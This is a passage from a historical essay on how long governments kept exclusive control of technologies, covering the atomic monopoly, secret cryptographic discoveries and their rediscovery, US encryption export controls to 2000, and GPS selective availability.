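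The monopoly may still have restrained the Soviet Union, because its leaders knew they could not retaliate in kind. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which would mean that the American monopoly had been restraining him. The timing fits, though the communist victory in China in October 1949 also gave him reason for confidence.

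Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, instead attribute American restraint to the Truman government's belief that it had plenty of time. In their model, two states bargain repeatedly, and in each round the weaker one has some chance of acquiring the new weapon. The stronger state is most tempted to attack first when the coming shift in power is large, likely and lasting. If each round is a year, an expected wait of 20 years means a 5 percent chance of losing the monopoly in any given year, and an expected wait of 4 years means 25 percent. An official who believed Groves would see little risk in waiting another year. Some historians put more weight on moral objections or on the weakness of the American army after demobilisation. The small stockpile also seems too strong a constraint to leave out, whatever officials believed about the time remaining.

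The American advantage was greatest after the monopoly had ended. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand. The monopoly therefore effectively lasted until the mid-1950s, several years after the first Soviet test.

### Why no private party has a bomb

No company, criminal group or terrorist organisation is known to have held a nuclear weapon. The public lag, counted from July 1945, has passed 81 years and has not ended, so we know only its minimum length (the case is censored). The formal restriction dates from August 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave the American government sole ownership of fissile material and the plants that produce it.

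Secret knowledge cannot explain why the restriction has lasted eighty years. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, hired young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967, three of them had produced a credible design. The public therefore lagged the government on the basic design by at most about 22 years.

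Fissile material is the main obstacle to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project spent about 84 percent of its roughly $2 billion on the factories that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4 percent on Los Alamos. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a bomb. Smugglers have been caught with weapons-grade material, but never with that much. Critics reject nuclear analogies for AI partly because each additional bomb needs more fissile material, whereas anyone can copy a computer file for almost nothing.

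Cost rules out most private groups but not all. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with assets of perhaps a billion dollars, looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Australia, but it turned to nerve gas instead. Centrifuges, which separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed, have since made enrichment much cheaper. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a private network that sold centrifuge technology from the late 1980s until 2003, but his known customers, Iran, Libya and North Korea, were all governments.

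A private group that could afford a reactor or enrichment plant would still have to hide it. These facilities take years to build, need specialised parts and occupy a fixed site, so a government has time to find and stop them. Even states struggle to keep them secret. Opponents of the Iranian government exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was working, and Israel bombed an unfinished Syrian reactor in 2007. A private group would also need its host government to tolerate the project.

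Treaties came too late to explain why no private party acquired a nuclear weapon in the early decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. It binds states and affects private parties only indirectly, through inspectors who track material that someone might otherwise steal or sell. In 2004, the UN Security Council first required every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear weapons.

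National law probably matters most for companies. DuPont, Union Carbide and General Electric ran American bomb factories under government contract, and had the skills and money that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They also had licences and other business to lose, and their only lawful customer for a bomb was the government that already employed them. A terrorist group would ignore the law, so the main obstacle for such a group is the shortage of fissile material.

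The restriction was much shorter for civilian nuclear power, where the government wanted private firms to take part. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. In August 1954, Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors, eight years after creating it, and allowed companies to build and operate them under licence. In 1957, a privately financed reactor built by General Electric at Vallecitos, California, began supplying electricity to the public grid. The public lag was about 15 years, if a licensed company counts as an ordinary buyer.

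Congress could open the nuclear power industry without giving companies the means to build a bomb because most power reactors use uranium that is only 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, too little to explode like a bomb, and because the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Civilian power could not be fully separated from weapons, since every uranium reactor also produces some plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

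## Secret discoveries in cryptography and their rediscovery

A mathematical discovery, unlike a nuclear bomb, requires no scarce material, so anyone who has the idea can use it. It stays exclusive only until an outsider thinks of it too. In the early 1970s, British and American cryptographers made at least two major discoveries in secret: public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography in a little over three years and differential cryptanalysis in about sixteen.

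### How public-key cryptography works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh describes banks sending vetted dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and the American government shipping tons of keys around the world every day.

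Public-key cryptography makes these deliveries unnecessary. Singh compares it to a man called Bob who hands out open padlocks to anyone who wants one and keeps the only key. Anybody can lock a box with Bob's padlock, but only Bob can open it. The best-known version is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and it builds the padlock out of arithmetic:

1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. He publishes the 33 and an exponent, 3.
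2. Alice wants to send him the number 4. She raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. Bob subtracts 1 from each of his primes and multiplies the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. He then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. The answer is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.
4. Bob raises 31 to the power of 7, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, Alice's message.

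An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, but needs the 7 to read the message. To find it, she has to split 33 into its two primes. That is easy with a number this small, but as far as is publicly known, nobody can do it when each prime has 300 digits.

### Two timelines

The British armed forces were worried about the cost of delivering keys, and in 1969 they asked James Ellis to look into it. Ellis was a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his clue came from a wartime report by the American company Bell Telephone. The report proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that the caller needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that a digital equivalent was possible in principle, using look-up tables too large to build.

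GCHQ's mathematicians then spent more than three years looking for a practical version. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, tells how Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined about six weeks earlier, heard about the problem from his mentor and solved it the same day in half an hour. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, describes what is essentially RSA, except that the published product also serves as the exponent. (In the example above, raising 4 to the power of 33 instead of 3 still leaves 31.)

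Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, tried to prove that the method could not work. He failed, and came up with a different one. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a version in which the message passes between sender and receiver three times. He later simplified it into a way of agreeing on a key. Two people each raise an agreed number to a secret power, divide by a second agreed number, and swap the remainders. Each then raises the remainder received to their own secret power and divides again. Both get the same result, which they can use as a key.

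Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 without a working method. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the American National Security Agency (NSA), Bomgardner reports that Ellis wrote a classified paper in July saying Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to find such a method. They found one in August, the same as Williamson's key exchange, and published it in November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed in April 1977 with a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

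| Discovery | Inside GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

The lag for the idea of public-key encryption exaggerates GCHQ's lead, because nobody could have used the idea before Cocks found a method. The lag for key exchange is uncertain. Written records date the simple version to the same month at GCHQ and Stanford, since Williamson wrote it up only on 10 August 1976, but Ellis says, without more detail, that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

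The NSA, which knew about the British work, recognised at once that the secret was out. On 15 October 1976 one of its officials, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". GCHQ nevertheless kept its papers classified for another 21 years. Its managers considered an announcement in the mid-1980s but backed out when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. GCHQ finally published the story online in December 1997. Blaze (1997) alerted a cryptography mailing list to it on the 16th, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, three weeks after Ellis had died. The secrecy therefore lasted almost 28 years, but for more than twenty of them the method was already public and only the credit for discovering it was still hidden.

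### What GCHQ gained from its lead

GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its discovery. Singh's explanation is that the computers of the early 1970s were too slow. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that one key exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes, though he thought special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph. He also wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove it secure, and he wished for someone who knew more number theory. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, points out that an academic in the same position could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

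Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Armies can pass keys down the chain of command, whereas businesses and private citizens often need to communicate with strangers. He adds that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. But he overstates his case when he writes that they did not see their discovery as an answer to the problem of delivering keys. Ellis began his work because of that problem, and his 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, already mentions setting keys remotely as a "very profitable use".

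Even people who might have benefited most from the secret learned of it from published work. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American*. American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA by 1986. Schneier dates the first military device with public-key cryptography, the STU-III, to the 1980s.

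Secrecy may have helped in another way, by keeping strong encryption from the people GCHQ and the NSA were listening to. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried in 1979 that public-key products would make life harder for the agency's analysts and that public awareness would erode its technical advantage. If GCHQ had published in 1973, those products might have arrived a few years earlier, though slow computers would also have delayed them. But by keeping the work secret, Britain lost any chance of a patent. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's application, but his managers overruled him. The company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million in 1996.

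Some historians at first doubted GCHQ's claim because the agency released retyped text in 1997 instead of the original papers. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", since nobody could rule out changes to the wording or the dates. Diffie accepted the claim anyway, and much better evidence has since emerged. Arenth's memo, written before Diffie and Hellman's main paper appeared, cites a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson, and Williamson's January 1974 paper refers to both Ellis and Cocks. GCHQ also released two of Ellis's original papers in March 2016, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016). Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early seventies, but no comparable evidence supports this. Campbell suspects that Inman had been badly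 briefed about the British work.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed and the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data such as bank transactions. It scrambles 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round uses eight look-up tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for choosing these S-boxes, and many people suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

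Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the DES design team, explained its choice of tables twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The team knew by 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept this secret because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

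The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages whose difference he has chosen. DES mixes in the key with XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Using the same key on both messages leaves their difference unchanged. For example, 1010 and 0110 differ by 1100. Under the key 0011 they become 1001 and 0101, which still differ by 1100. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key.

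The S-boxes make some output differences more likely than others. Coppersmith gives the example of an input difference for which 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. An attacker can combine these probabilities to predict the most likely path of a difference through the whole cipher. If a pair of encrypted messages has the predicted difference, it probably followed that path, and the attacker can work backwards to find some bits of the key.

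IBM defended against this attack by making every path improbable. Its designers allowed no S-box to send more than 8 of 32 pairs to the same output difference, and connected the S-boxes so that a difference in one soon spread to others. The attacker's best path survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. A full attack must get through twelve rounds this way, or six pairs of rounds, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt roughly that many messages of the attacker's choosing, which is infeasible in practice.

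The rediscovery showed how much this care mattered. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) broke an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer and found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker.

The rediscovery started with FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Bert den Boer broke its four-round version in 1988 using some of the same ideas. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, applying it to FEAL. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) is dated 19 July 1990 in manuscript.

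The attack therefore stayed secret for about sixteen years, and possibly longer, because Coppersmith does not say whether the NSA knew of it before IBM did. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known of the attack all along, but he would not say whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known.

Unlike GCHQ, IBM used its secret immediately, so DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of. Whether the NSA also used the attack to read foreign messages is not public. Outsiders eventually went further than the designers had. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, which was new when Coppersmith wrote, needs less text than the attack IBM knew about and lets the attacker use whatever messages the victim sends. As far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM's criteria did not include the rule that would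 have given the best protection against it.

### The unexplained correction of SHA

A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short digest, which for the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) is 160 bits long. Digital signatures depend on hash functions because people usually sign the digest rather than the message. If a forger finds a collision, which is two messages with the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

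The American government adopted SHA, which the NSA had designed, in May 1993. In April 1994 NIST, the government's standards agency, announced a planned correction to a "minor flaw" that NSA researchers had discovered, but did not describe the flaw. The correction added a one-bit rotation to the step that expands each block of the message before the scrambling begins. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) made the correction effective from 2 October 1995, also without giving a reason for it.

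In August 1998, Chabaud and Joux, two researchers at a French military electronics centre, published an attack on SHA-0, the original version of the Secure Hash Algorithm. Their paper, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, showed how to find two messages with the same digest in about 2<sup>61</sup> operations. The standard method, trying messages until two digests match, needs about 2<sup>80</sup>, or half a million times as many. The attack relied on the step that the NSA had changed, and was no better than the standard method against the corrected version. Xiaoyun Wang, a Chinese mathematician, had found much the same attack in 1997. Researchers outside the NSA therefore found the flaw three to four years after it was announced, and longer after the NSA's own discovery, whose date is unknown. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) describes the French attack as only a partial explanation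 for the withdrawal of SHA-0, so the NSA may have known a better attack.

### Why one secret lasted three years and another sixteen

The number of people looking doesn't explain well how long each rediscovery took. Open research in cryptography was tiny when Diffie and Hellman began and grew quickly after they published, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret throughout that growth. A larger field may help explain why the flaw in SHA came out so soon, particularly as the researchers who found it could build on Biham and Shamir's work.

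Practical demand explains more of why some secret discoveries were rediscovered sooner than others. Anyone planning a large computer network in the 1970s had to think about how to deliver keys, and Diffie and Hellman offered public-key cryptography as a solution to that problem. Fewer people had a reason to develop general attacks on ciphers like DES until companies began to offer competitors to it, such as FEAL. DES may also have discouraged the search, because IBM had designed it to resist differential cryptanalysis, and a researcher who tried that method on the full cipher would have got poor results.

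Published hints helped outsiders when they identified which problem to solve. GCHQ took three years and ten months after Ellis's proof to find a working version of RSA, while outsiders took ten months after Diffie and Hellman publicly described the same problem. The correction to SHA was an even better hint because it identified the faulty step. The S-boxes were a poor hint. By late 1976, Hellman and his colleagues had worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables, but they did not discover what the rules were for.

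Three cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence. They are also evidence only about the public lag. A foreign intelligence agency that made the same discoveries would have had the same reasons to keep them secret, so the rival lag could have been much shorter without anyone outside knowing.

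## Export controls on strong encryption, to 2000

By the 1980s, anyone with access to a good library could learn how strong encryption worked. The American government could still stop American companies from selling finished encryption products to foreigners, but people inside the United States could buy and use any encryption they liked.

Encryption was on the US Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which had no deadline for deciding and often gave no reason for refusing. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, describes two purposes for the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because its intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages. It also wanted to influence what companies built, and licensing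 gave it a detailed look at their products.

The controls had exceptions. Foreign banks could usually get strong encryption because the government wanted to protect the financial system, and American firms could usually get licences for their own offices abroad. In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to ease the export rules for mass-market programs with keys limited to 40 bits. The National Research Council's study found no technical basis for that limit and judged it most likely a political compromise.

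### How much harder a longer key is to search

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 bits, each a one or a zero, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 16 more bits, so it is 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times harder to search than a 40-bit key. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key and is about 310 trillion trillion times harder to search.

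| Key length | Possible keys | Difficulty compared with 40 bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 65,536 | 9½ days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years |

The last column assumes a machine that tries 88 billion keys a second, a speed a private group reached in 1998. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. The figures apply only to ciphers in which both sides share a secret key. Public keys must be much longer to give the same protection, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. The export rules capped public keys separately, at 512 bits.

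### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He hurried to release it in June 1991 because the Senate was considering a resolution that manufacturers should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. A friend posted it to an internet discussion group with the tag "US only". Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled that he had thought the tag controlled where the posting went. The tag was only advisory, and PGP soon spread around the world.

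Volunteers from several countries helped write PGP 2.0, which came out in September 1992 with much better cryptography. It used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. Zimmermann (2021) writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that a retired NSA scientist later told him the agency had worried most about the published source code, the human-readable form of the program, because it would teach other people to write such software.

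The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the export rules. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to explain why. Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular. The National Research Council's committee understood the government's reasoning, since two copies of a good encryption program abroad are harmless to an intelligence agency but 20 million might not be. But the regulations did not mention the number of users.

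The government also treated source code on paper differently from the same code on a disk. When the engineer Philip Karn asked about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, the State Department allowed the book but not a floppy disk of the code printed in it. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. The committee answered that typing is one more obstacle and gives an adversary a chance to make mistakes.

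In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the export rules applied, but had still received no answer when Zimmermann made his 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*. Hortmann's *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) describes reconstructing the program in Germany by scanning the book, which he said any bookstore could supply.

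Activists repeated this on a larger scale with PGP 5.0. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that they bought the source code in mid-June 1997, printed in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway for scanning. According to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a note posted to a cryptography mailing list, about 80 volunteers corrected the scanned text and finished at a hackers' gathering that August. The export ban on electronic copies therefore delayed a legal foreign version by roughly two months.

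### Foreign products

Foreign companies sold encryption too. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Critics of the controls often cited this survey, but the company had obtained and examined only a small fraction of the products. The National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better.

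Foreign companies were much further behind in general-purpose software with encryption built in. A government study in January 1996 found no such products from outside the United States. But foreign programmers were already writing the components. In Australia, Eric Young had written SSLeay, a free version of the software that encrypts web connections, which other developers could use to build full-strength encryption into their own products.

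### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In February 1995 he sued the government, arguing that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech, and in December that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint (censorship before publication). That same month the government moved the rules to another department, so Bernstein had to challenge them again. He won in August 1997, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Patel suspended her order while the government appealed.

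In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with Judge Patel in the Bernstein case. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules burdened scientific expression and gave officials "boundless discretion". The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another federal judge had dismissed a similar suit by Karn in 1996. The Bernstein case put pressure on the government, but no court order ever lifted the export controls.

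### Breaking the permitted keys

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign users a version with 40-bit keys. In July 1995 a programmer posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, decrypted it in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Three people in Britain, Australia and Sweden had done so two hours before him. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

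A purpose-built machine was much faster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 and less than a year building one to attack DES. On 15 July 1998 it found a 56-bit key after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possible keys. According to EFF, American officials had maintained that decrypting one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. The group published the machine's design only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules. EFF (1999) announced that the machine and a worldwide network of computers had together found another key in under 23 hours.

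### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to release stronger encryption without losing the ability to read it. The NSA had designed a chip for telephones, Clipper, which used a secret cipher with an 80-bit key, about 17 million times harder to search than DES. The administration was willing to let companies export it because the government would hold a spare key:

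1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each kept half of a copy.
2. For each call, the telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen.

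Clipper failed mainly because it was voluntary. According to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, the administration did not seek to restrict other encryption inside the United States, so customers could choose products the government had no key to. Zimmermann (1995) wrote in *Author's preface to the book*, "Your telephone will someday have Big Brother inside." Foreigners had even less reason to trust an American agency with their keys. Because the cipher was secret, only a few invited experts could check it.

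The chip also had a technical flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong cipher and lock out the police. The receiving chip checked the data for the police with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could generate random data until some of it passed. This took about 65,536 tries, or less than an hour.

After Clipper failed, the administration kept the idea of a spare key. In 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved organisation held copies of the keys. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council's committee advised against promoting such schemes aggressively and recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export.

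### The legal end

On 30 December 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a backup way to decrypt data. Officials checked their progress every six months. The rule also exempted printed source code, though the government reserved the right to control books that a computer could scan.

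When controlling exports, the Commerce Department normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. President Clinton exempted encryption from this requirement, declaring that exports might harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad.

The administration held that position for about three more years. In September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, it announced it would generally allow exports of 56-bit products. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes this as a retreat from the demand for spare keys. A year later, the administration announced it would drop the limit on key length for most customers.

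The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies sell encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad, usually after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source code on the internet if they notified the US government. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits, and sales of specialised products to foreign governments still needed a licence. In October the US stopped treating government customers in the European Union and eight other countries differently from private ones.

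### When the controls stopped working

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption lasted about six years, from 1992 until the government allowed exports of 56-bit products in 1998. Limits on longer keys remained until January 2000. Controls on DES lasted about 21 years, from its adoption in 1977 until 1998, with exceptions for uses such as banking. How long the controls were effective depended on who wanted the encryption.

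| Foreign user | Effective end | Time the rule outlasted it |
|---|---|---|
| Major governments | Never effective, since they made their own ciphers | The whole period |
| People willing to install a separate program | September 1992, with PGP 2.0 | 7 years 4 months |
| Ordinary users of American browsers and office software | About January 2000 | Almost none |

The difference between the last two groups was convenience. The National Research Council's committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download an encryption program, but most users relied on whatever came with their software. Large companies also wanted products from an established supplier that would support them. The rule could therefore affect millions of people who never thought about encryption, even if it failed to stop a determined criminal.

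Supporters of the controls argued that they had kept traffic readable for years, and pointed out in 1996 that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States and foreign companies had not filled the gap. But it noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, although no law stopped them. Later events also suggest that the controls were not the only reason encryption spread slowly. Even with the limits gone, it took until early 2017 for half of the pages loaded in the Firefox browser to arrive encrypted. The best evidence for the government's case would be a record of what the NSA read because of the controls, and that is not public.

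Critics argued that the controls mainly weakened security for ordinary users, including Americans. There is good evidence that the controls weakened the products. Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in shops in the United States, but far more Americans used the 40-bit version because they could download it. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers had to replace to get stronger encryption. Companies often sold the weaker version everywhere because maintaining two was expensive.

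The damage this did is harder to measure. The committee estimated the affected market at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year, but its high estimate was more than a hundred times larger. The well-known breaks of 40-bit keys were demonstrations, and victims of real eavesdropping would rarely have noticed it. One multinational company did tell the committee that intruders had copied files at its office in China, where the export rules had hampered its use of encryption.

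Some of the damage appeared long after the controls ended. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the old export keys so they could communicate with outdated software. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick them into using a 512-bit key, which by then cost about $100 in rented computing time to break.

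## GPS selective availability, 1990 to 2000

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that lets anyone with a receiver work out where they are. From March 1990 to May 2000, under a policy called selective availability, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate and kept full accuracy for receivers that held a secret key. Workarounds made the policy ineffective years before the government ended it, much as they had done with the export rules on encryption.

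### How a receiver finds its position

At least 24 GPS satellites circle the Earth at a height of about 20,000 kilometres. Each carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from directly overhead takes about 0.067 seconds.

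Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. But light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, and the cheap clock in a receiver can easily be wrong by more than a millionth of a second. The clock error changes every measured distance by the same amount, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to calculate the error along with latitude, longitude and height.

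Selective availability used this sensitivity to time by making the satellites' time signals run slightly early or late. A shift of 100 billionths of a second makes a measured distance wrong by 30 metres. The satellites also broadcast slightly false data about their own positions. The errors drifted in a way that kept users from quickly averaging them out. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, they also followed a code, so an authorised receiver could remove them.

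The best-known measurement of GPS error under selective availability is 45.0 metres, less than half the usual figure of 100 metres. It comes from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, published by the National Geodetic Survey, the American government's surveying agency. On 1 May 2000, the last full day of the policy, 95 percent of the positions recorded by a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, fell within that distance of the centre. On 3 May, 95 percent fell within 6.3 metres.

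In its specification, the government promised civilian users worldwide a position within 100 metres of the true one 95 percent of the time, and in practice they often did better. The Erlanger measurements came from a single site, where a surveyor's receiver compared two radio frequencies to cancel the delay that the upper atmosphere adds. This correction hardly affects the 45-metre figure. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding 15 metres of atmospheric and other error to 45 gives only about 47. The correction matters much more with selective availability off, when ordinary receivers were accurate to about 10 to 20 metres, compared with 6.3 metres at Erlanger.

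### A civilian signal that worked too well

The designers of GPS gave it a precise signal for the military and a coarser one that would be easier to pick up. They expected the coarse signal to be accurate to 100 metres at best, but tests in the 1970s measured 20 to 30 metres. Defence officials then looked for a way to make it less accurate. According to Aviation Today, they originally called this "accuracy denial" and chose the gentler name "selective availability" when civilian use began to grow in the late 1980s.

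The 1973 memo that set up the GPS programme told its designers to consider civilian needs, and the Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access in 1981 (Weeden 2025). Many histories nonetheless trace civilian use to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the Reagan administration promised to make GPS available to civilian aircraft once it was working. Weeden, a space policy analyst and former air force officer, shows that the promise changed little, given the earlier plans, but former officials told him that people on the civilian side of later arguments kept citing Reagan's statement.

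The military turned on selective availability for its new generation of satellites on 25 March 1990. The older satellites, which the air force had been launching since 1978, had broadcast the civilian signal at full accuracy, so the earliest civilian users lost accuracy they already had.

Less than six months later, the military turned selective availability off again. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the American forces gathering in Saudi Arabia had too few military receivers, so they bought civilian ones. Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998) puts the number of commercial receivers used in the Gulf War at more than 9,000. This was the first war in which selective availability might have hindered an enemy, but the American military was better off without it, because the satellites could not degrade the civilian signal for Iraq alone and a degraded signal would have misled the American troops who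 carried civilian receivers. Full accuracy lasted from September 1990 until 1 July 1991.

### Differential GPS

Civilians could remove most of the error without the key. They needed a second receiver at a place whose exact position they already knew. This technique is called differential GPS:

1. Surveyors measure the position of a fixed station to within centimetres. From that and the satellite's broadcast position, the station calculates that a certain satellite is 21,000,000 metres away.
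2. The station times the satellite's signal and gets a distance of 21,000,045 metres, which is 45 metres too long.
3. It broadcasts a correction of minus 45 metres for that satellite, and a separate correction for every other satellite in view.
4. A ship 100 kilometres away measures its own distance from the same satellite as 21,030,047 metres. It applies the correction and gets 21,030,002, which is only 2 metres too long.
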